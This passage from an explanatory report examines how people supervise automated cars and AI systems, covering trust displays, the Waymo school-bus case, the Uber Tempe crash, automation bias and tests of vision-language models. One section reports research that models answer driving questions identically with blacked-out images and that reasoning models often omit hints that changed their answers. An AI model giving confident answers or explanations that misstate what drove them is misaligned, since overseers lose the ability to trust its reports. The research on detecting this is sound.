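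Kunze had 34 people ride in a simulated car for 20 minutes while doing a search task on a tablet. The car drove itself at 70 mph and was supposed to alert them when they had to take over. Half of them had the heartbeat display. Near the end, the car handed back control seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another vehicle was overtaking on the right.

Drivers shown the heartbeat had an average trust of 43% when they could see about 400 metres and 77% when they could see about 1,000 metres. Among drivers not shown it, trust did not rise and fall with visibility, although they could see the same fog. Drivers shown the heartbeat also solved fewer search tasks as visibility fell, which suggests that they were watching the road or the display more.

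To measure awareness, Kunze paused the simulation without warning, blanked the screens and asked four questions about the car's lane and the vehicles nearby. Drivers shown the heartbeat answered 46 of 68 questions correctly, compared with 33 of 68 for the other drivers. This is better evidence than a self-rating because the answers could be checked against the simulation. But the significance test treated each driver's four answers as independent, so it probably overstated how certain the difference is.

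At their closest point after the takeover, drivers with the heartbeat were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others. They did not respond significantly faster, so the larger margin may have come from knowing more about the traffic before they acted. They also reported more effort, at 5.5 compared with 3.7 on a seven-point scale. In a later experiment, Kunze found that a display drivers could take in without looking directly at it needed less monitoring and kept the benefits for trust and driving.

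These results depend on the display showing the uncertainty accurately. Kunze set the heartbeat according to the fog, whereas a real car would have to estimate its own reliability and could overestimate it. A confidence score beside each box would not help with a lorry the system had missed, because the lorry would have no box. For a full second before the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's log recorded "no vehicle" rather than a vehicle detected with low confidence. A general indicator might still have warned the driver that the car's perception was poor, but only if the software had some other sign of trouble, such as a dirty camera or heavy rain.

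### More trust without better detection

The argument for transparency is that a car that fails without warning may still drive smoothly until it is too late, so its behaviour gives the driver no reason to intervene. Displaying what the car perceives and plans to do gives her a chance to notice the mistake sooner. The heartbeat display also shows that information about the system can lower trust when trust should be lower, as well as raise it.

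However, a display may convince drivers that the car is competent without helping them see what the car has missed. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) compared two levels of information from the car with a control condition. Both levels raised trust, but only the fuller one raised measured awareness. The sparser information did not help drivers enough to understand the obstacles on the road. Aghaei (2022), in *Designing HMIs for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, found that a new display improved people's understanding of what the system was going to do and what they had to do, but not their awareness of the traffic. Aghaei attributed this to the display distracting them.

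*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, describes a simulator experiment with 48 drivers. One group saw only whether the automation was on. A second group also saw green bars on the road that showed how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before the cruise control could no longer cope, and received a takeover request whenever the cruise control couldn't cope. A third group had the bars, the requests and a small diagram of the surrounding traffic.

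Drivers with the bars and requests trusted the automation 1.6 points more on a seven-point scale than the first group did. But they looked later and for less time at signs of trouble ahead, such as a queue of braking cars. None of them acted before an event began in any of their 128 scenarios. Some moved a foot towards the pedal and then waited for the request. Adding the traffic diagram reversed this, and the odds that drivers acted or prepared early were 2.6 times those of the first group.

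When drivers had to intervene, those with the bars and requests still kept a larger gap than the first group, because the requests never failed. In a silent failure, no request comes, and a driver who waits for one is worse off. The bars and requests always came together, so it is unclear how much of the waiting each caused. The requests seem the more likely cause, because they gave drivers something to wait for.

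The traffic diagram also used the true positions of the other vehicles, which the simulator supplied and no real car has. It showed the vehicles that mattered to each conflict, so it could not have missed the lorry. A diagram based on the car's own sensors could miss it, and might then make an occupied lane look empty.

Drivers found the automation more satisfying when the display showed only the bars and requests than when it also showed the traffic diagram, but they anticipated trouble less without the diagram. A carmaker that chose between these displays by asking drivers how satisfied they were would probably pick the wrong one. A better test would leave some hazards off the display and record how soon drivers look at them on the road.

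## Asking the system what it has seen, and answering its questions

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a question about it. The worker gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus. The car had no driver to read a display, so the person supervising it learned about the scene mainly through the question.

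NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary account. Shortly before 8 a.m., the bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

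The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The NTSB has not determined a cause, and its account doesn't explain what the agent could see or why the agent answered "No". Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report critical of the industry from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the case as a reason to doubt that driverless cars ignore dangerous advice. The order of events supports that doubt but doesn't prove that the car moved because of the answer.

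Waymo had finished installing a fix for a related fault in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also investigating another Austin case, from 25 March.

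### What a narrow question leaves unchecked

The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A bare "No" could mean that the agent saw another kind of vehicle, saw a school bus with its signals off, or could not make out any signals in the picture.

The prompt also left out whether children were crossing and whether there was any other reason to stay put. An agent could answer it correctly without looking at the pavement. Like a mark in the cueing experiments, the question gives no reason to search for anything else.

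The way companies organise the work probably adds to this. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents answer specific requests rather than watch vehicles continuously, with about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. An agent therefore has not seen the half-minute before a request. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that it measures agents on correctness and handling time. An agent judged partly on speed has little reason to look for hazards that nobody asked about, although nothing published shows that the agent in Novi hurried.

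The companies' main safeguard is that the vehicle can reject advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that its software acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. This should work well when a suggested path would hit a cyclist, because the vehicle's own sensors can detect the cyclist. It is weaker when the advice is about a fact the software could not determine, which may be why it requested help.

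Even then, the software should combine the answer with its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it estimated an 80% chance of active signals before asking, and that agents answer this prompt correctly 98% of the time. A "No" would still leave a 7.5% chance that signals are active. A second, independent "No" would lower that to about 0.2%, but two agents looking at the same poor picture would often make the same mistake.

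A 7.5% risk is too high when a wrong "No" may send the car past a child stepping into the road and a wrong "Yes" only delays it for a few seconds. The prompt could ask separately about the lights, the stop arms and people nearby, accept "can't tell" as an answer, and end with an open question about other reasons to wait. Open answers take longer to write and are harder for software to use, but the delay is usually acceptable when the car has already stopped.

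Remote staff also need information that the system's question doesn't cover. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that its staff can see what the car's software perceives and what it intends to do. An agent who can see that the car plans to drive on has a chance to object, even when the question was only about lights. The experiment with remote assistants described earlier found no benefit from marking objects in the video, but it tested only complete marks.

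### Whether an answer comes from the picture

A vision-language model takes images and produces text, so a car equipped with one could answer a driver who asks what is ahead. The answer will usually be fluent, but it may be based on what is normal on roads or on the wording of the question, rather than on the camera images.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built a benchmark called DriveBench to test whether vision-language models rely on the image when they answer questions about driving scenes. They asked 12 models questions about the original images, then about images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness, motion blur or an obstructed lens. Finally, they replaced the images with solid black. A model that relies on the image should do much worse with a black one.

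The clearest results come from multiple-choice questions about what an object in the scene was doing, such as whether a car was turning. Each question had three choices, so guessing would score about 33%. The table gives accuracy for the models that beat guessing when given the image.

| Model | With the image | With a black image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
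| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well when a black image replaced the picture. People scored 93.3% with the original images and much lower when the images were damaged, while most models' accuracy hardly changed. Without the black-image test, someone might have mistaken the models' stable accuracy for robustness.

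The models had other clues. Each question named the camera and the object's position in the frame, which makes some actions more likely than others. A model can also improve its score by giving common answers. In the data from which the benchmark drew its questions, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own next move, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced them.

The large drops in the last three rows are the better sign, because they show that those models' correct answers had depended on the image. Two of the models fell below chance, perhaps because they sometimes declined to choose. A supervisor would prefer such a model to one that answers just as confidently when its camera has failed.

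GPT-4o's score with a black image may be inflated by how the benchmark's questions were chosen. Xie and colleagues favoured ones that GPT-4o could answer, and it may have answered some of those by guessing from the text. All of these models are at least two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current car would do. A carmaker can still run the test on any model by blanking the camera feed and counting how many answers stay the same.

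### Omission, invention and agreement

A scene description can omit something that is there, such as a lorry, or invent something that isn't. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes a test, *HallusionBench*, that separates inventions caused by language habits from those caused by misreading the image. A model can also answer "yes" to a leading question such as "Is there a lorry ahead?" because the question suggests one.

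DriveBench provides little evidence about omission, the failure that matters most here. Its multiple-choice questions name an object and its position, so the model never has to find the object. A model could answer them all correctly and still leave a lorry out of its description of a scene.

The wording of a question can affect how accurately a model answers it. In one test, the questions mentioned the damage to the image, for instance by referring to "the snowy day". Compared with the same questions without the mention, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on darkened images, 9 on foggy ones and 6 on rainy ones. LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 points on average. Some answers also stated that the image was too poor to judge from, which was rare without the mention.

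Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that models can recognise a bad image but acknowledge it only when prompted. That fits the answers that admitted uncertainty. But the wording may also have led the models to express doubt about things they could make out. In one darkened scene, GPT-4o identified a bus and a pedestrian without difficulty. A driver who asks "What can you see in this fog?" may therefore get more doubt than the picture warrants, and one who doesn't mention the fog may get too little. It would be safer to ask separately, in neutral words, how clear the camera picture is.

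A system may describe picture quality correctly and still not take it into account in its other answers. LLaVA-1.5 was among the better models at naming the weather in an image, at up to 70% correct. But when asked about moving objects, it answered "going ahead" under every kind of damage, whatever the image showed. Like the pilots with inert knowledge, the model could state the relevant fact but did not use it.

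### Reasons given for an answer

A driver might also ask the car why it gave no warning, and could easily believe a reply that named something sensible, such as a clear lane. DriveBench, which required models to explain their answers, gives reason to be cautious about such replies. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o's responses to black images scored about 95% as high as its responses to real images. Another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, did the scoring and considered the quality of the explanations. If a model cites the angle of a car in a black image, its explanation cannot describe how it reached its answer.

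Researchers at Anthropic tested written reasoning more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint to a text question, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. So a model can follow a leading remark and then give a full explanation that never refers to it. None of the questions concerned driving, and newer models may do better or worse.

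In a car, the model that talks to the driver may be separate from the software that issues warnings. In that case, unless the engineers give the model a record of why a warning didn't sound, its explanation would be a guess.

If the car says "I gave no warning because the lane is clear", the driver can look to check that the lane is clear, but she can't tell by looking whether that is why the car gave no warning. To test that, someone has to change the supposed reason, for example by running the same scene with and without a lorry in the lane, and see whether the warning changes.

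### A questioning procedure

The supervisor should first ask for a full list of what the system has detected, before she names any hazard. If she starts with "Is there a lorry?", a "yes" might only be agreement with her suggestion. It is much better evidence if the system lists a lorry before she mentions one. These lists tend to stop early, so she should follow up by asking about places ("What is in our lane beyond the debris?") rather than types of object. If she has already mentioned a lorry, a tester would do well to start a new session, since the earlier wording may still influence later answers.

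For each object on the list, she should then ask where it is and what the car will do about it. She can easily compare a location with the road, and a vague or wrong one suggests that the model has guessed. She should ask about the planned response because a system can detect a hazard and still handle it badly, as some Waymo cars did before a fix in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its signals were still active, because the software had determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and ought to move. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. Asking one of these cars only whether it had detected the school bus would not have revealed the problem, since it had.

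Next, she asks a control question about a hazard that she knows is absent. The hazard should be plausible, such as a motorcycle in a stretch of lane that she can see is empty, because a model might answer "no" to an elephant without using the image at all. The control measures how readily the model answers "yes", which greatly affects how much a "yes" raises the probability of a hazard. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a lorry stands in 2% of such scenes and that the model answers "yes" for 95% of real lorries. If it also answers "yes" in 5% of scenes without a lorry, a "yes" raises the probability of a lorry to 28%. If it does so in 40% of them, the probability rises only to 4.6%.

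One control is a weak test. A model that answers "yes" for 40% of absent hazards will still pass a single control 60% of the time, and three in a row about 22% of the time if its answers are independent. A tester can ask hundreds of controls, but a driver who asks one and gets a correct "no" has learned only a little. One wrong "yes", however, is a good reason to discount the model's other "yes" answers.

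Finally, she should repeat the question with different wording or a different image. If the model answers "yes" to both "Is the lane beyond the debris clear?" and "Is the lane beyond the debris blocked?", one answer must be wrong. Asking in the same words again mostly tests whether the model repeats itself. To vary the image, a driver can switch to full-beam headlights where that is safe, or wait until the car is closer. A tester can also black out the picture or edit the lorry out of it. If the description stays the same, it did not depend on the lorry. If the model doesn't mention the lorry in either version, the tester can't tell from its words whether it missed the lorry or detected it but didn't mention it, and would have to look at the model's internal activations.

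### Asking about the lorry

At 70 mph the driver has no time for any of this. Suppose instead that she is driving through roadworks at night at 10 mph, in a car that can answer questions aloud. The chime sounds for the debris 75 metres ahead, and she glimpses a dark shape beyond it. She will reach the debris in about 17 seconds and the lorry in about 34.

She asks for everything in the lane ahead, and the car lists only the debris. This shows very little except that the answer omits the lorry. It doesn't show that the model used the camera, because the engineers may have given it access to the warning that has just sounded.

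The supervisor asks what is in the lane beyond the debris. If the system answers that the lane appears clear, she has an explicit claim where before she had none. But a model with no usable picture might give the same answer, because an empty lane is the best guess for almost any stretch of road. The answer is useful evidence only if testers have found that the model rarely gives it when a dark vehicle is standing there.

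If the answer is instead that a large vehicle is standing about 150 metres ahead, she has good evidence of the lorry, because she did not suggest it and the position matches the shape she saw. She still doesn't know whether the cruise control will respond, so she asks what the car will do, and it replies that it will slow down. That doesn't establish that the car will stop, or that it is slowing for the lorry rather than the debris. Unless the maker has connected the model to the planning software, the reply may only describe what carefully driven cars usually do.

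If the car had called the lane clear but then said "yes" when she asked directly whether there was a lorry, she couldn't tell from the two answers alone which was right. If it also said "yes" when she asked about a motorcycle on the empty stretch before the debris, she should give its "yes" about the lorry almost no weight. That would not make the lorry any less likely, because the dark shape would still be there and she would have to judge it by eye. She should be slowing down throughout, since none of these answers could show that the lane was clear.

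### When there is no time to ask

A driver at 70 mph needs about 97 metres to stop. The lorry is 150 metres away when the chime sounds, so she has 53 metres to spare, which the car covers in 1.7 seconds. Asking even a short question and hearing the reply would take longer, so if she asks before braking, she will probably hit the lorry even if the answer is correct.

Remote assistance has the same limit. Waymo told the senator in its letter that the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds", and that the service is not designed for avoiding collisions, which the car has to do by itself. The median network delay from American centres is only about 150 milliseconds each way, so the agent presumably spends most of the time looking at the scene and choosing an answer.

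Asking makes sense when waiting is safe, as it is for a delivery robot at a kerb or a tester replaying a recording. The car in Austin had already stopped, so it too could have sent a second question before it moved.

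## Deciding when to intervene

At 70 mph, the driver has to act before she knows what the dark shape is or why the car hasn't warned her of it. When the chime sounds for the debris, the lorry is 150 metres away, and she will reach it in 4.8 seconds. A car like the Mach-E needs about 50 metres of hard braking to stop from that speed, so she has 3.2 seconds after the chime to notice the shape, realise it is a hazard and start braking.

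Researchers often measure takeover time, the interval between a request to take over and the driver's response. *Asleep at the automated wheel* found that drivers who had been on a long automated drive took an average of 2.4 seconds to switch off the automation after a request. About 30% of the drivers who were short of sleep were slower, averaging 3.2 seconds. The driver approaching the lorry has 3.2 seconds to brake, so a response time of 2.4 seconds would leave her 0.8 seconds to spare, and a response time of 3.2 seconds would leave none. In a silent failure there is no request, so she must also notice the hazard within the 3.2 seconds available.

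### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but did not alert its operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system, and one operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing, when the car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

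The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded. After the first radar detection, its classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | System's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
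| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
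| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Identifies an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it predicted that an object classified as "other" would stay still. After briefly tracking an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that the object would follow its lane. The software therefore did not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

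When the software finally predicted a collision, it applied a rule for emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The rule suppressed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. No alert sounded when that second began. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake only if it could avoid the collision within its own limits. If it couldn't, it only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

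When the lost second began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. At the braking force that police measured for that car and road, it could have stopped in about 21 metres, ignoring the time brakes take to reach full force. When the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 metres away.

All four explanations for a system's silence set out earlier apply here except "not sensed". The software detected an object but never recognised it as a pedestrian, its path forecasts screened the object out, and the emergency rule held back the warning for the last second.

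The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. That estimate looks cautious, because NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop from the time to impact. A car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed, so an operator could have started braking somewhat later and still stopped in time.

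About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. She could respond to a timely alert, but the episode may also have given her reason to expect one whenever she needed to take over.

The car began to slow about 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. Even an attentive operator who saw the pedestrian and felt the car slowing could have wrongly concluded that the system was responding to her.

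Uber had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the Volvo's radars might have interfered with the ones Uber had added. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the standard car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

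### Complacency and automation bias

The NTSB identified the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Automation complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system and its output, usually because the system rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the final trip, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving.

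A supervisor who breaks a rule against using her phone is not necessarily complacent in the researchers' sense. But Uber rarely checked the cabin videos and had still caught 18 operators breaking the same rule over the previous 11 months, so the problem went beyond one person.

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues did much of the research on complacency. In the experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman mentioned earlier, even the better-performing group caught only about half of the automation's failures. The NTSB also cites findings that complacency is lower in simple tasks and that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving a car so that it fails less often can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining failures.

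Automation bias is the closely related tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. It leads people to miss problems that the aid didn't report (errors of omission) and to follow wrong instructions from the aid (errors of commission). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment measuring both kinds of error, which she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to 100 events over about 67 minutes.

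Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aid's users also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one user followed none, and 23% followed all six.

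On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. A driver might likewise rate her car as unreliable and still fail to look beyond the debris, so asking how much she trusts the car may not show how much she relies on the absence of further warnings.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. A carmaker that counted only total errors would have a good case for fitting the aid. The extra omissions would be hard to see in that total, although they could include the most dangerous events. Missing a gauge had no serious consequence in this experiment, so people might try harder when driving a real lorry. But an event came about every 40 seconds, which gave the students far more reminders to check than a motorway driver gets.

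### Monitoring over time

Supervisors also get worse at monitoring as a drive goes on. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, had 22 people monitor a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and report hazards that it could not detect. Their detection rate fell by more than 30% over the drive, and their responses slowed. They found the monitoring demanding and stressful, so having too little to do can't alone explain the decline.

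Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reported that detections fell by as much as 21% in a follow-up experiment by researchers at Rice and Texas Tech universities. Sixty drivers passed cars waiting at junctions in fog and pressed a button if one stuck out into their lane. Most of the drop came between the first ten minutes and the second. The drivers did worse when cars appeared every two seconds than every four, which suggests that overload contributed more than boredom did.

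False alarms fell during the drive too, so part of the decline may have come from drivers becoming less willing to call a car dangerous. The task also differed from supervising a car on a motorway. The dangerous cars stuck out by only 38 centimetres, and each car was visible for about a third of a second. A stopped lorry is a much larger target, but a driver may go years without meeting one, while the dangerous cars in the task appeared about once a minute.

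Tiredness adds to the problem. In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, drivers in automated cars showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes, and several closed their eyes for long periods. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then only after about 40 minutes.

Drivers using automation may not notice that they react later to hazards. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University experiment in which people covered about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. With automation, they rated their situation awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Downes doesn't give the size of either difference. If the same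 is true on real roads, drivers can't rely on feeling alert to judge whether they are ready to take over.

Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) report a less discouraging result in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*. Participants did visual tasks of various lengths before seeing a road scene, then pressed a button if it contained a hazard. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. An obvious danger straight ahead may capture a driver's attention almost regardless of what she was doing before, but she has to be looking at the road when it appears. The Tempe operator looked up about a second too late. Pressing a button also takes less judgement than choosing whether to brake or swerve.

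Simulator studies of silent failures also suggest that people can take over without an alert. Drivers in Wang and colleagues' experiment usually took over, though they knew from practice that the car could fail.

### Three rules for intervening

The driver can wait for an alert, act on her own evidence, or act on any mismatch between the scene and the system. For example, the display might show no box for a shape in her lane, or her car might keep its speed as the shape gets closer.

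Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers meet 1,000 dark shapes on the road, of which 100 are stopped lorries and 900 are harmless shadows or signs. The car gives an alert in time for 40 lorries and a false alert for 9 harmless shapes. Drivers who rely on their own eyes brake in time for 85 lorries and needlessly for 90 harmless shapes. The display leaves out half the harmless shapes, so drivers who act on any mismatch between the display and the road brake needlessly for 450 of them, but brake in time for 95 lorries.

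| Rule | Late takeovers | Needless takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for an alert | 60 | 9 |
| Act on one's own evidence | 15 | 90 |
| Act on any mismatch | 5 | 450 |

Compared with waiting for an alert, acting on one's own evidence prevents 45 late takeovers but causes 81 needless ones, or 1.8 for each late one prevented. Acting on any mismatch prevents 10 more late takeovers but adds 360 needless ones, or 36 for each late one prevented. Hitting a stopped lorry at motorway speed is far worse than slowing down unnecessarily 36 times, so the mismatch rule is the best of the three here.

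The result depends on how often the shapes are lorries. If only one in a thousand were, the driver would make about 4,000 needless takeovers for each additional late one the mismatch rule prevented, and she would often brake for signs. She should therefore use the rule only for objects in her path or moving towards it. The rule also fails when the display shows a lorry that the cruise control will ignore, as Ford's would at this speed, because she sees no mismatch until the car fails to slow.

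If drivers became less vigilant during a long drive and their detection rate fell by 30%, those acting on their own evidence would take over too late for about 40 lorries instead of 15. That is still fewer than the 60 late takeovers among drivers who wait for an alert. The mismatch rule would also work less well, because drivers can't compare the display with a shape they haven't noticed.

Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had made an error or misclassified an object. The tablet in the car showed only the route and the car's movement, not the objects the system had detected, so an operator could not have seen the classifications change. In the Tempe crash, an operator who waited for the alert would have had 0.2 seconds before impact, while an attentive operator who acted on what she saw would have had at least 2 seconds.

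Needless takeovers can be dangerous. Hard braking on a motorway endangers the traffic behind, and taking over can switch off steering assistance that the driver expects to stay on. A carmaker might also reasonably worry that drivers who keep intervening needlessly will stop intervening at all, much as people respond less to alarms that are often false.

But the driver can brake gently before deciding whether to make an emergency stop. Suppose she brakes at 3 metres per second squared for the first 1.7 seconds after the chime while she tries to make out the shape. She would then have about 2.5 seconds left before she had to brake hard, compared with 1.5 seconds if she had kept her speed. If the shape turns out to be a shadow, she has briefly slowed by about 11 mph.

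This also gives her a sensible threshold. If a late takeover is 100 times as bad as a needless one, she should intervene whenever the chance of a lorry is above about 1%. In the earlier example, the chance was 10% after she glimpsed the shape, even after counting the car's silence as evidence of a clear lane, so she should be slowing down well before she is convinced that there is a lorry.

### Can people supervise systems that rarely fail?

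All of these rules except waiting for an alert require the supervisor to keep watching. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this is unrealistic. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask people to monitor the automation and deal with whatever it can't handle. People can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. The supervisor's skills also decline from lack of use, which leaves her poorly prepared to take over when the automation fails.

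The vigilance experiments support her, as does the failure of some obvious remedies. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, the kind that matters when a system does not report a lorry. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not reported.

That last finding and NTSB's view of the Tempe crash may both be right, though they seem to conflict. NTSB concluded that Uber removed a safeguard when it went from two operators in each car to one about five months before the crash. Two people who rely on the same aid can miss the same event, but a second person in the Uber would probably have noticed a colleague looking at a phone. NTSB also saw the second person's role as partly to remind the operator of their duties.

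The opposing view is that human monitoring fails because of how designers arrange the job, and that gaze tracking, practice with failures and shared control can keep people effective.

Driver-monitoring systems in conventional cars typically look for signs of trouble in steering and pedal inputs, but a driver makes few of these when the car is driving itself (Cabrall, 2020). Gaze monitoring uses a camera to track her eyes instead. *Using Driver State Detection in Automated Vehicles* describes a system that gave drivers feedback throughout the drive whenever it classified them as distracted. Live feedback of this kind could have caught the Tempe operator, who looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The cameras in her car recorded this, but nobody was monitoring them live.

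In San Antonio, though, the Ford's eye-monitoring alerts did not prevent the crash. A camera also can't establish that someone has noticed what she is looking at. *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, 2021) cites several studies in which people who missed an unexpected object had looked at it for about as long as people who noticed it. Pupil size may be more informative. In Kennedy's analysis of 60 people flying simulated landings, those with wider pupils were more likely to notice a truck on the runway.

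The same experiment gives some support for leaving supervisors part of the work. People were least likely to miss the truck when the landing was partly automated. Miss rates under full automation and manual flying were not significantly different, which suggests that too much work can be as harmful as too little. *Boring and Demanding* similarly suggests that a secondary task may reduce the decline in drivers' vigilance. A task that takes their eyes off the road could cancel the benefit, and the NTSB criticised Uber for giving its single operator a tablet to use while watching the road.

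Shared control goes further by having the driver and the car steer together, so the driver never stops driving. The runway result is compatible with this idea but doesn't test it, because automating part of a landing differs from having two controllers act on one steering wheel.

Practice with failures has helped mainly where failures were frequent. Students with an alarm that missed most failures kept checking the gauge, and the drivers in the silent-failure simulator experienced seven failures in one session. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. The Tempe operator trained for at least three weeks, in a programme that included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and then had months of mostly uneventful trips.

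Bainbridge's argument is about failures so rare that a supervisor may go months without one, which short experiments can hardly test. If a car missed a stopped vehicle once in 1,000 hours, 60 drivers supervising it for 40 minutes each would have about a 4% chance of meeting even one such failure between them. Experimenters have to make failures far more common, which probably makes their participants more alert than ordinary drivers. The results in favour of practice are therefore harder to apply to real roads than the decline in vigilance, which appeared even with hazards every minute or so.

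A company can also give the supervisor more time to intervene. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and left Volvo's collision warning and braking switched on. It also removed the one-second delay and cut the maximum speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. A car braking from 25 mph stops in less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph.

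## Testing from outside whether the warnings are complete

A driver may go years without meeting a stopped lorry, but a tester can put one in the road as often as she likes. Because she knows it is there, she can measure how often the car reports it and whether debris in front of it makes a report less likely. She can do this without access to the car's software, by comparing what is in the scene with the chimes, icons and boxes that the car produces.

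### Planting hazards in a scene

A useful basic test has four versions of one scene: an empty lane, debris alone, a lorry alone, and both together. The speed, light and distances are the same in all four. Suppose a tester runs each version 300 times and gets these invented results.

| Scene | Runs with a debris warning | Runs with a lorry warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 6 | 3 |
| Debris only | 285 | 3 |
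| Lorry only | 6 | 270 |
| Both | 285 | 180 |

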